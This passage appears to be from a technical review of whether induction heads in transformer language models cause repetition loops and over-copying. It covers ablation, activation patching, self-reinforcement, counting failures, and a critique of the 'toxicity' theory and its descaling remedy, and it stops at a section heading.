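# Induction heads as a cause of repetition loops and over-copying in language models

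## How a copying head could trap a model in a loop

A language model is in a repetition loop when it keeps repeating the same sequence of words, usually until it reaches a length limit. Over-copying is a related fault in which a model reproduces material from its prompt when the task calls for something else. One possible explanation is that both are caused by induction heads, small components inside the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Researchers can test this explanation by locating these heads and switching them off. Doing so could also weaken in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, because induction heads contribute to it.

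*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical case. Its model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words of Wikipedia text. Given a passage about a crater on the Moon, the model wrote one sentence about the crater's age, then "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and then repeated that second sentence again and again with nothing in between. People hardly ever write this way. Only about 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before.

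### The parts that write a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the new token joins the context, and the model computes the next one from the longer text.

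Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. This vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, each layer adds to it, and the model computes the logits from the result. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and each head assigns those tokens weights that sum to one. Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time, each responding to some pattern in that position's stream and adding its own contribution. Since only attention heads move information between positions, they are the natural place to look for copying.

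### The induction circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. Suppose a model has just read the second A in a text of the form A B … A.

The first head, a previous-token head, operates at B. It attends to the token just before B and writes into B's residual stream that this token was A. The second head is the induction head. At the second A, it attends to the earlier position marked as preceded by A, which is B, and raises B's logit. The circuit needs both heads because an attention weight depends only on the contents of the two positions it connects, and without the first head, nothing at B's position would record what came before it. For the same reason, a single-layer transformer cannot contain an induction head.

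The rule works for any A and B, so it doesn't rely on memorised word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where neither grammar nor meaning could help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying). On ordinary text, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head promotes "sat on the mat". Repeating an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once is a simple form of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues argue that the same heads also match text that is similar but not identical, such as a word and its translation.

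This copying can become a loop. Once the head has promoted B and the model has written it, B is the current token, and the head finds whatever followed B last time. The only weak point is where the end of the sentence has to lead back to its beginning. After the first South Crater sentence, the context held several full stops followed by different words, so a match on the full stop alone was ambiguous. After the second, the context contained "highlands", a full stop and "The South" in that order. Heads often match several preceding tokens at once, and such a head could now copy the whole cycle.

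### Measuring a head and removing it

The prefix-matching score says how far a head behaves like the second half of this circuit. Researchers show the model $N$ tokens in random order, then the same $N$ tokens again. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, who use the name "induction score" and set $N$ to 1,000, take an average over the second copy, which comes to

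$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a(N+k,\; k+1)$$

Here $a(p, q)$ is the head's attention from position $p$ back to position $q$. The $k$-th token of the list is at position $k$ in the first copy and $N+k$ in the second, and the token that followed it the first time is at $k+1$. The score is the average attention from $N+k$ to $k+1$. It is 1 if the head always puts all its attention there and close to 0 if it puts almost none there.

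The score measures where a head attends, but not whether it copies what it finds there. It is also continuous, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the chosen cutoff. Olsson and colleagues saw a clear subset of high-scoring heads in their models, but Bajaj and colleagues report average scores between 0.26 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.54 (the base version of Mistral 7B), with most heads in a model scoring fairly close together.

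A high score is only a correlation, so researchers test whether a head causes anything by removing its contribution, a method called ablation. They can set the contribution to zero (zero ablation) or to its average (mean ablation); mean ablation disturbs the rest of the network less. Bajaj and colleagues gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle. They measured the probability the models gave to the word that had followed it, averaged over 5,000 shuffles. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability fell from 0.0042 with the highest-scoring head removed to 0.0002 with the top hundred removed. As a control, they removed a hundred random heads, which raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma 2.

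In that experiment, removing the high-scoring heads from the base versions of Mistral and Llama made the models more likely to write the current word a second time. This complicates the use of head removal to cure loops, because a model that repeats one word forever is also in a loop.

Ablation can also mismeasure a head's contribution. In a transformer made only of attention heads, the logits are close to a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing one head gives a fair measure of its share. Olsson and colleagues point out that feed-forward layers make this measure less reliable. Removing a head can push later neurons outside their normal range and disrupt behavior the head had no real part in. A second head may also do the same job, so that removing the first changes little even though it normally contributes.

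Activation patching is more precise than deleting a component. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, then replace a component's activity in one run with its activity from the other. For the induction circuit, the first text could be A B … A and the second C B … A, which has no earlier A to match. If inserting the induction head's output from the first run into the second raises the logit of B, that output carries the copying effect. The model itself produced the inserted activity, so patching is less disruptive than deletion.

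A related test directly supports the two-step account. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described it in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the attention patterns of the previous-token head and the induction head in a two-layer model with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, an exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the loss in prediction quality that ablation had caused. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and also matching on two preceding tokens recovered a further 10%. The textbook description therefore covers most, but not all, of what the induction head did in that small model.

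### Self-reinforcement

Repetition makes further repetition more likely, an effect Xu and colleagues call self-reinforcement. To measure it, they took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (novels, Wikipedia text, and strings of random tokens), wrote each one out 100 times in a row, fed the result to their model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. With further copies, the average probability rose almost continuously and then levelled off. The share of tokens that were the model's first choice, which are the ones greedy decoding would write, rose too. Probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to this effect, because the text it writes is already probable under the model.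 Xu and colleagues made these repeats by hand, but they also checked the crater passage, a loop the model had produced by itself, and the probability of "located" rose along the same curve.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the effect in every model it tested from two families, OPT and LLaMA, up to 65 billion parameters. In one LLaMA example, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of the final "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. The earlier work by Xu and colleagues found only a weaker effect for strings of random tokens, but in these larger models the probability of even random strings came close to 1 after enough repeats. Yan and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of training text explain the difference.

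Another experiment kept just two tokens constant from one repeat to the next and filled every other position at random. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from 0 to about 0.4 within several repeats. An induction head would produce this result, because it completes the pattern A B … A with B. When random tokens separated the pair, the probability still rose to about 0.2, however wide the gap. A head that matches only the current token cannot explain this second result, because the current token is then random and has no earlier occurrence to match. Some of the self-reinforcement therefore probably comes from looser matching or from other parts of the model.

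Recent work finds the same effect. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a pruned Llama model (one made smaller by deleting some of its parts) 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, each repeated ten times. The probability of the next repeated token climbed quickly and levelled off at a high value. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports the same tendency in two models that listen and speak at once. The test inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a conversation and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both models said the word more often when it had been inserted more times.

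All of these results measure only the model's output. They establish that feedback exists, and induction heads are a plausible source, but any component that responds to repeated text could produce the same curve.

### A worked example of the feedback

The numbers that follow are an illustration and come from no real model. Suppose a sentence already stands $n$ times in the context and the model is partway through writing it again. An induction head gives each earlier copy of the next token a raw weight of 20, against 100 for everything else in the context. Its weights must sum to one, so the share of attention that falls on the copies is

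$$\frac{20n}{20n+100}$$

This example assumes that the head adds 10 logits times this share to the copied token. Before the head acts, a rival token that would lead to new text is ahead by 4 logits. The last column shows the same head at half strength.

| Earlier copies | Share of attention | Logits added | Logits added at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
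| 4 | 0.44 | 4.44 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 21 | 0.81 | 8.08 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 9.52 | 4.76 |

From the fourth copy on, greedy decoding picks the copied token. Each new copy increases the share of attention, and nothing in the arithmetic reverses the trend. If the head's output is halved, greedy decoding picks the copied token only from the 21st copy on. If the maximum gain is below 4, it never does, because the share of attention never reaches one.

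Weakening the head also makes the loop easier to escape when the model samples. If we count only the two rival tokens, the repeated token's probability under a full-strength head approaches 99.8% as the number of copies grows. At that probability per token, the model repeats a whole ten-token sentence about 98% of the time. At half strength, the limit is 73% per token, and the model repeats the whole sentence about 4% of the time. The loop is still the most probable path, but sampling soon leaves it.

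The illustration leaves out the sentence's other tokens, which each real repeat also adds and which compete for attention. It also leaves out a real model's many other heads and its neurons, which may strengthen or weaken the effect. The shape carries over to real models, where Xu and colleagues also measured a rise that flattens towards a ceiling.

### Starting a loop and sustaining one

In this example, the rival still has the higher logit with one, two or three copies in the context, so greedy decoding would never produce enough copies for the head to outweigh it. Those copies must come from another source. The head could start the loop alone only if the rival's lead were small. For example, a single earlier copy is enough to overcome a lead of 1.5 logits. Starting a loop and sustaining it may therefore have separate causes.

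*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a loop can start without copying. In its example, a maze has one hub with five branches, and the walks in the training data take the correct branch with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell the branches apart spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding does it every time. A small transformer trained on such walks shuttled between the start and the hub. In real reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, Pipis and colleagues saw fairly ordinary probabilities at the beginning of a loop and growing confidence with every repeat. They call this growing confidence a catalyst because it deepens loops however they began.

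*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also separates what starts a loop from what sustains it. In its account, a model starts to loop when its reasoning reaches an impasse or when a calculation fills the context with recurring digits, and attention to recent text then keeps the loop going.

Lee and colleagues put the division into a formula. Let $R$ be the probability that the output enters a loop at all, $\rho$ the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and $\ell$ the number of steps it must last before it counts as a loop. Then

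$$P(\text{loop}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\,\ell}$$

The probability that a loop starts and lasts $\ell$ steps is the probability of entering it times $\rho^\ell$, where $\rho$ is the probability of continuing at each step. If $\ell$ is 50, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts $\rho^\ell$ from 0.61 to 0.08. By this estimate, even modestly weakening whatever sustains loops should remove most of the long ones.

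Small changes can also prevent a loop from starting. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with an unpruned Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced only the first two tokens there with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of texts that looped fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. But about two in five of the texts that had looped did so again, a higher rate than among all the texts, so the original two tokens were not the only cause.

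Models that reach the same repeatable token can also differ in whether they stay on it. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started models from random pairs of tokens, had each repeatedly choose its most probable next token from the last two alone, and recorded where it ended up. Pythia models and the larger GPT-Neo models, which share the same training text, both reached the line break most often, but Pythia then stayed on it and GPT-Neo almost never did. A window of two tokens leaves little for an induction head to search, so the result is not evidence about these heads in particular. It does show that training text, whose role a later section discusses, does not determine both whether a model reaches a repeatable token and whether it stays there.

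To test whether induction heads sustain loops, one would let an intact model fall into a loop, then weaken the heads and check whether the loop ends more often than when an equal number of other heads is weakened. The result could depend on timing. In the worked example, halving the head's output after ten copies ends the loop, because the head then adds only 3.33 logits, less than the 4 needed to continue. After thirty copies, the halved head still adds 4.29 logits and the loop continues. So if weakening the heads late doesn't end a loop, they may still be sustaining it.

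To test whether induction heads start loops, one would weaken them until the first repeat and then restore them, or patch in their activity from a run that did not loop, and count how many texts still enter a loop. Removing the heads for the whole run, as in the Llama 3.1 experiments described in a later section, can show that they matter but cannot distinguish starting loops from sustaining them, because the number of loops would fall in either case.

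Rising attention to repeated text is weaker evidence than any of these interventions. Repeated text gives an induction head more to match, so its attention to earlier copies would rise during a loop even if another component were causing the loop. An intervention can also reduce loops by damaging the model so badly that it can no longer write sentences. Any count of loops therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of text quality and a test of whether the model can still learn from examples in its prompt.

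## Asking Qwen to repeat a word 512 times: the "toxicity" theory and its remedy

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attribute repetition loops directly to induction heads. They argue that during repetition these heads dominate the model's output and keep other attention heads from contributing, which they call toxicity. As a remedy, they propose descaling, which multiplies the induction heads' output by a factor that shrinks as the model generates more text.

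They posted the paper in May 2025. Shuxun Wang, its first author, withdrew it that December with the comment "Need to be refined". *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published three months later, still uses the theory to explain why models repeat themselves. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed reply, so the best evidence about the theory is the paper's own numbers and some related experiments on counting.

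### The repetition test

Wang and colleagues asked five models to write a word a given number of times, from 2 up to 512, and counted the copies. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models wrote more copies than requested, and when asked for 512, Qwen kept repeating the word uncontrollably.

Unlike in the South Crater loop, the user asked for this repetition. The first 512 copies are correct, and the only fault is that the model doesn't stop there. At every step, it could continue with the word or with something that ends the answer, such as an end-of-text token or a closing remark. It may keep repeating the word because something raises the word's score too much, as the toxicity theory holds, or because the score for stopping doesn't rise enough, which would happen if the model had lost count. Wang and colleagues reject the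 second explanation, but an overshoot looks the same in both cases.

They also found that common and rare tokens behave differently in this test. The textbook induction rule doesn't predict this difference, since it works the same way for any token. Something else must also affect the result, perhaps how probable the model finds the token before any copying. The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured also depended on a sentence's initial probability.

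Besides overshooting, models can fail by dropping the word and drifting into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure, which a later section covers.

### From patched heads to a toxicity ratio

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues use activation patching. They give each head a causal importance, written $I_{(i,j)}$ for head $j$ of layer $i$. In outline, a patching score of this kind is a difference between two runs:

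$$I_{(i,j)} = \ell(\text{head } (i,j) \text{ patched}) - \ell(\text{nothing patched})$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for the copied token, and the importance can be positive or negative. Wang and colleagues compute each head's importance once per model, on synthetic copying tasks, and label the top 2% of heads as induction heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so about 16 of its 784 heads would get this label.

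The toxicity ratio at step $t$ is the share of all the heads' importance that belongs to the heads on the list:

$$\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal{H}_{\text{ind}}} |I_{(i,j)}|}{\sum_{(k,l)\in \mathcal{H}} |I_{(k,l)}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{\text{ind}}$ is the set of induction heads and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads. Wang and colleagues call the induction heads toxic when the ratio exceeds 0.65. If induction heads make up 2% of all heads and hold 65% of the importance, the average induction head matters about 90 times as much as the average other head. Wang and colleagues report that the ratio is high in loops and lower in ordinary tasks, as the theory requires.

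That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The heads were selected because they matter for copying, so a high ratio on another copying task is expected. Ordinary tasks involve less copying, so the ratio would be lower there even if the heads were harmless. Testing the theory requires comparing faulty copying with correct copying, rather than copying with other work. One way is to compare the hundredth copy under two prompts, one asking for 512 copies, where the hundredth is correct, and one asking for 50, where it is an error. Toxicity would explain the error only if the ratio were higher under the second prompt, or if that prompt produced a signal to stop that the heads outweighed.

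The ratio is also weaker evidence that induction heads "shut out" other heads than the word toxicity suggests. If the induction heads and the other heads each have a total importance of 10, the ratio is 0.5. If the induction heads' importance then rises to 40 while the others stay at 10, the ratio rises to 0.8, even though the other heads contribute as much as before. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so a large contribution from one doesn't delete a contribution from another. It can outweigh the other in the final choice of token, but that depends on the size of the two contributions in logits, which the ratio doesn't measure.

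Both sums also leave out feed-forward layers. A ratio of 0.65 therefore means 65% of the attention heads' total importance, however much of the output those heads account for. If a feed-forward block were producing the repeated word or keeping the answer from ending, the ratio would not show it.

### What one repeated word leaves open

*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) counts induction heads separately from a simpler kind, called self-finding heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than to the token that came next. In the paper's example, the sequence is "a b c d e c d e c d e" and the next token should be "c". From the last "e", an induction head attends to the earlier "c"s that followed an "e", and a self-finding head attends to the earlier "e"s. If both heads copy what they attend to, only the induction head continues the pattern.

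With a single repeated word, this difference almost vanishes. Suppose the model has written "apple" 512 times, and each copy is one token. At the last copy, a self-finding head attends to copies 1 to 511. An induction head attends to every copy that came after another copy, so it attends to copies 2 to 512. The two heads share 510 of these copies, and every copy is "apple", so both promote the same word. Patching either head would reduce the model's preference for "apple", and the result would look like proof that an induction head was responsible.

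Wang and colleagues add to the confusion by defining prefix matching as attention from the current token back to its own first occurrence, which is what a self-finding head does. The standard score, as Bajaj and colleagues compute it, counts attention to the token immediately after that occurrence. The two definitions would pick out different heads on a list of varied tokens. The heads Wang and colleagues found may still be mostly true induction heads, since they were chosen by causal importance in copying, but the 512-word test cannot confirm this.

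A repeated phrase would make a better test. If the model has to write "red lamp river" again and again, a self-finding head at "lamp" promotes another "lamp", which works against the phrase, while an induction head promotes "river". Hiraoka and Inui's way of sorting heads would show which kind sustains the repetition. A phrase would also be closer to the loops people meet in practice, which mostly repeat more than one word, as the South Crater passage did. Wang and colleagues concede in their limitations that synthetic copying tasks may not reflect natural repetition.

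### The entropy argument

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that toxic heads cause the model's choices to narrow. It concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is greatest, at $\log|V|$, when all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally probable. The lemma ties the expected fall in entropy at each step to the toxicity ratio:

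$$\text{expected fall per step} \;\propto\; \tau_t \cdot \log|V|$$

The more the induction heads dominate, the faster the entropy collapses. But the proof assumes that the model starts from a nearly uniform distribution, which is unrealistic. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a uniform distribution would have an entropy of about 11.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The model's entropy in ordinary text is much lower. Wang and colleagues report a perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token) of 2.21 for text that Qwen generates. The logarithm of 2.21 is 0.79, so the model typically has roughly 0.79 nats of entropy to lose at each token, and less once it has begun to repeat.

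At the 0.65 threshold, the lemma's expression equals 7.8 nats times a constant. Unless that constant is below about 0.1, a single step would have to remove more entropy than the model had. The lemma can't describe the hundredth "apple" in a row, when the model already gives the next word a probability close to 1, though it might describe the first steps of a model that starts with all next words about equally likely.

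Even with better assumptions, falling entropy would not be evidence for induction heads in particular, because any component that makes the model more confident of the next token lowers the entropy. A model correctly following the instruction to write one word 512 times should also be close to certain for the first 511 transitions, so low entropy does not indicate a fault until the model passes 512 repetitions.

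### Losing count as a rival explanation

Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) ran the closest thing to an independent version of the test in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*. They asked models to write a letter or a five-letter word a given number of times, from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. Llama 3.3 70B tended to write too many copies, as Wang and colleagues' models did. When asked instead how many copies a list contained, it gave numbers that were too low. A head that overproduces copies could explain the first error, but not obviously the second. A model that keeps poor track of how many items have appeared would make both errors.

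Llama's accuracy depended heavily on the instructions. Hou and colleagues measured each error as a fraction of the target and averaged over the two kinds of task. Llama's average error was 0.21 with instructions to count visibly using numbers or markers, 0.69 with no advice, and 1.32 with instructions not to count. Undershooting can't produce an error above 1, so the 1.32 average must include some counts more than double the target. When told to count visibly, Llama numbered its items in every valid trial of the writing task and made only one error.

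The good results with numbering fit both explanations of the overshoot, so they don't establish that the trouble is counting. Numbering gives the model a visible record of how far it has got, but it also breaks up the run of identical tokens. In a list such as "1. Q, 2. Q, 3. Q", an induction head that matches on "Q" would promote an old number. The model has to override that to write the next number, so the good results do show that copying can be resisted.

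Hou and colleagues also made a comparison that separates the explanations better. They asked for random letters instead of one letter repeated, and the errors followed similar trends. Letters recur in a random string, since there are only 26, but the letter that follows varies, so an induction head has no consistent next letter to predict. If models misjudge the length of these strings in much the same way, most of the misjudgment probably has nothing to do with copying. Repeated items did seem slightly harder than varied ones, mainly when models had to count a given list.

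Three things limit how far this carries over. The targets went no higher than 100, and Hou and colleagues did not examine attention heads. They also retried any run that hit the token limit and discarded a trial after repeated failures, so their data would mostly exclude true runaway loops, the case Wang and colleagues most want to explain.

Hou and colleagues looked inside the 70-billion-parameter Llama while it wrote "apple" repeatedly. When the prompt let it count only "in its mind", its last-layer activations moved steadily along their main direction of variation as it wrote more words, with a correlation above 0.83. So the model carries some signal of its progress, but Hou and colleagues suggest that it lacks a way to compare this signal with the number in the prompt. If they are right, the overshoot comes from a missing stop signal, and weakening the copying heads would target the wrong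 mechanism.

### Why the hundredth copy looks like the hundred and first

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with stopping. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) compares two inputs that are identical except that the second ends with one extra copy of the last token. It proves that if information about position fades with distance, the model's final vectors for the two inputs become arbitrarily close as the inputs get longer. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so beyond some length the two are identical, and the model has to give the same answer to both.

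To see why, suppose a simplified head spreads its attention evenly over one summary of the prompt and $n$ copies of a word. The prompt's share is $1/(n+1)$. Going from 10 copies to 11 lowers the share from 0.0909 to 0.0833, a difference the next layer can easily use. Going from 512 copies to 513 lowers it only from 0.001949 to 0.001946, so the head's output is practically constant by then.

If "apple" is the most probable token after 400 copies and the final vector has stopped changing, "apple" is also the most probable token after 500 and after 5,000. Greedy decoding therefore repeats it endlessly, even if no head grows stronger along the way. Induction heads might be part of the reason the word stays probable, but the model doesn't stop because nothing in its state distinguishes the 512th copy from the others.

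Barbero and colleagues saw signs of this in a deployed model. They gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model, a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. Once the row reached around 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". When asked to count the ones in a row, it often said 100 regardless of the true number.

Newer work on counting suggests that the collapse is partial. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times a word appeared in a list and trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. For lists of 3 to 15 words, the probes recovered the correct number even in models that answered wrongly. In three of the models, a feed-forward block late in the network overwrote the correct number. For example, Llama 3.2 1B answered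 "8" to a list of ten. The 8 first appeared after the feed-forward block of layer 14, while attention did not change the leading number. Disabling the block changed the answer. Venkatesh also found no sign that attention had collapsed onto a few of the repeated words.

Venkatesh's tests included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Wang and colleagues used for their remedy. It counted ten repeated words correctly but became less accurate on longer lists, which went up to 40, so it is unlikely to keep exact count at 512. It also failed to detect when "banana" replaced the word at one place in the middle of the list. Bai and Mehrotra found in *Count Me If You Can* that large counts remain readable inside two models of about 30 billion parameters, but that the internal states for neighbouring large counts lie three to six times closer together than those for small ones. This is consistent with the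 direction of Barbero and colleagues' theorem, though the count is not completely lost.

This evidence means that Wang and colleagues had no good reason to set aside the possibility that Qwen overshoots because it loses count. It doesn't prove that explanation, because counting an existing list is a different task from writing one of a requested length.

### Descaling by a logarithm

Whatever the cause of the overshoot, weakening the heads during generation is a direct experiment on the theory. Wang and colleagues multiply the output of each listed head by

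$$\frac{1}{\log(t+c)}$$

where $t$ is the number of the generation step and $c$ is a constant, which they set to 2. They reason that the heads get more to match as repetition goes on, so the brake should tighten with time.

The effect on the toxicity ratio follows from its definition. Dividing the importance of the induction heads by $\log(t+c)$ and leaving the other heads as they were gives a new ratio:

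$$\tilde{\tau}_t = \frac{\tau_t}{\tau_t + (1-\tau_t)\log(t+c)}$$

This assumes that a head's importance shrinks in proportion to its output and that the other heads don't compensate, which may not hold in real networks. With natural logarithms and a starting ratio of 0.65, the factor and the new ratio are as follows.

| Step $t$ | Factor, $c=1$ | Factor, $c=2$ | Factor, $c=10$ | New ratio, $c=2$ |
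|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 1.44 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.29 |
| 512 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues state that the new ratio never exceeds the old one, but in the first row, at $t=0$, it rises from 0.65 to 0.73. This happens because the logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and dividing by a number below one makes the heads stronger. Numbering the first token 1 instead of 0 fixes the problem for $c=2$ but not for $c=1$.

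More importantly, $c$ has little effect on the factor after the early steps. By step 100 the factors for $c=1$ and $c=10$ differ by about 2%, and by step 512 they agree to three decimal places. Yet Wang and colleagues report, from tests on the same 512-copy task, that $c=1$ controls repetition too weakly, $c=10$ restricts the heads too much, and $c=2$ is best. The first few dozen tokens would have to cause these differences. That could happen if the early steps determined whether the model entered a steady loop, but here the user has asked for the repetition and the model enters the loop under any setting. It is therefore hard to see how a constant with almost no effect after step 100 could determine whether the model stops at step 512.

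The factor also depends only on the number of tokens written, not on whether they repeat. At token 512 of a normal answer, the induction heads work at 16% of their strength, just as they do in a loop. In a summary of a long contract, the heads that help copy names and clause numbers from the prompt would be weakest at the end. Tying the factor to the number of repeats in the output would leave ordinary text unaffected.

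### The results for a target of 512

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of scaling the heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also measured the perplexity of stories, technical writing and conversation generated by the model.

| Scaling of the heads | Copies written (target 512) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | runaway | 2.21 |
| $1/\log(t+2)$ | 118.9 | 2.25 |
| $1/t$ | 186.7 | 2.27 |
| Constant 0.5 | runaway | 2.31 |

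According to the paper, the model with descaling "accurately follows repetition counts up to 512", but 118.9 is less than a quarter of 512. If accuracy is the aim, $1/t$ did better, although Wang and colleagues present the logarithm as the best of the three. The column is described as the final generated token, which doesn't support reading the figures as the number of copies beyond the target, where lower would be better. Even on that reading, the model would have written about 631 copies instead of 512, which is 23% too many.

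The logarithm seems to end the loop at a time set by the schedule. The requested number appears nowhere in the formula, so the heads are weakened by the same amount at each step whether the prompt asks for 200 copies or 512. For the output to end in the right place, some other part of the model has to track the count and trigger the stop. The output ended near 119, but it should have ended near 512 if Qwen was tracking the count and descaling simply let through a stop signal that is normally suppressed. The early ending suggests either that the weakened heads could no longer keep the model on task or that a mild preference for stopping, present all along, finally outweighed the tendency to repeat.

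The remedy's timing also looks arbitrary under the theory's own threshold. If a loop has a ratio of 0.85 before scaling, the logarithm brings it below the 0.65 threshold after about 19 tokens. A starting ratio of 0.9 takes about 125 tokens, and 0.95 takes about 28,000. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, a modest difference in a loop's strength decides whether the remedy works almost at once or never within a normal answer. This may be why Wang and colleagues warn that other models would need their own calibration.

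A starting ratio of about 0.9 would fit two of the results quite well. Halving the heads would lower it only to 0.82, still above the threshold, so the runaway output would continue. The logarithm would end the loop near token 125, close to the reported 118.9. But the third result does not fit. With a factor of $1/t$, the ratio falls below the threshold at the fifth token, so the model should have stopped repeating early, yet it wrote 186.7 copies on average.

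By that point the $1/t$ factor is 0.005, which is close to removing the heads. Under the logarithm, the heads still had about 21% of their strength when the output ended, some forty times as much. From the second token on, $1/t$ weakens the heads more than the logarithm does. If these heads sustained the repetition, it should have ended sooner under $1/t$, but it lasted more than 50% longer. Something other than the listed heads must be able to keep the word repeating. It could be feed-forward neurons, heads outside the top 2% that take over, or the instruction in the prompt, which asks for 512 copies.

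The experiment shows that scaling these heads changes the length of the output, but it would need a control with other heads to show that induction heads are special in this respect. The control heads could be drawn at random from outside the 300 highest-scoring ones, as Bajaj and colleagues did, to exclude strong induction heads. If scaling 16 such heads by $1/\log(t+2)$ also ended the output after 100 to 200 copies, the effect would come from disturbing the network in general.

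### What the perplexity figures can tell

Perplexity rises from 2.21 to 2.25 under the logarithm, so the model gives the average token about 2% less probability. This small rise does not show that descaling is almost harmless, though Wang and colleagues take it as evidence for that. Perplexity also barely changes under $1/t$, where the heads are nearly gone after the first few dozen tokens. Most tokens in a story or a conversation are predictable from grammar and nearby words, so the few that depend on matching something far back in the prompt have little effect on the average.

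Perplexity of generated text is also a poor way to detect loops. A model stuck on one sentence assigns high probability to each next word, so its text would score close to 1, the best possible value. The figures are reassuring only if the texts were good, and perplexity alone can't establish that.

The remedy's most important drawback is its effect on in-context learning. Wang and colleagues write that $c=2$ leaves the model's core abilities intact and that $c=10$ impairs in-context learning, but they don't report measuring in-context learning at either setting. They also acknowledge that suppressing the heads "could inadvertently weaken in-context learning capabilities".

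A standard few-shot test might not have caught the damage. The prompt typically holds several labelled examples, and the model answers with a single word, which is the first token it generates. At that point $c=2$ has hardly weakened the heads, or has even strengthened them, depending on whether the count starts at one or zero, while $c=10$ has already cut them to below half strength. Such a test could make $c=2$ look harmless and $c=10$ harmful, even though the two are practically the same for the rest of a long answer. A fair test would need answers that run to hundreds of tokens and depend on the prompt's examples right to the end, such as a long list translated into a made-up code that the prompt defines.

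*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes up this trade-off directly, with experiments that the next section describes.

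## Removing induction heads from Llama 3.1: fewer loops, worse learning from examples

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, by Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, measures both loops and in-context learning in one model, which Wang and colleagues did not do when they descaled Qwen's heads. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Removing the 31 heads that looked most like induction heads stopped many loops, but the model also lost much of its ability to learn a simple pattern from examples.

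### Foo, Bar and the final colon

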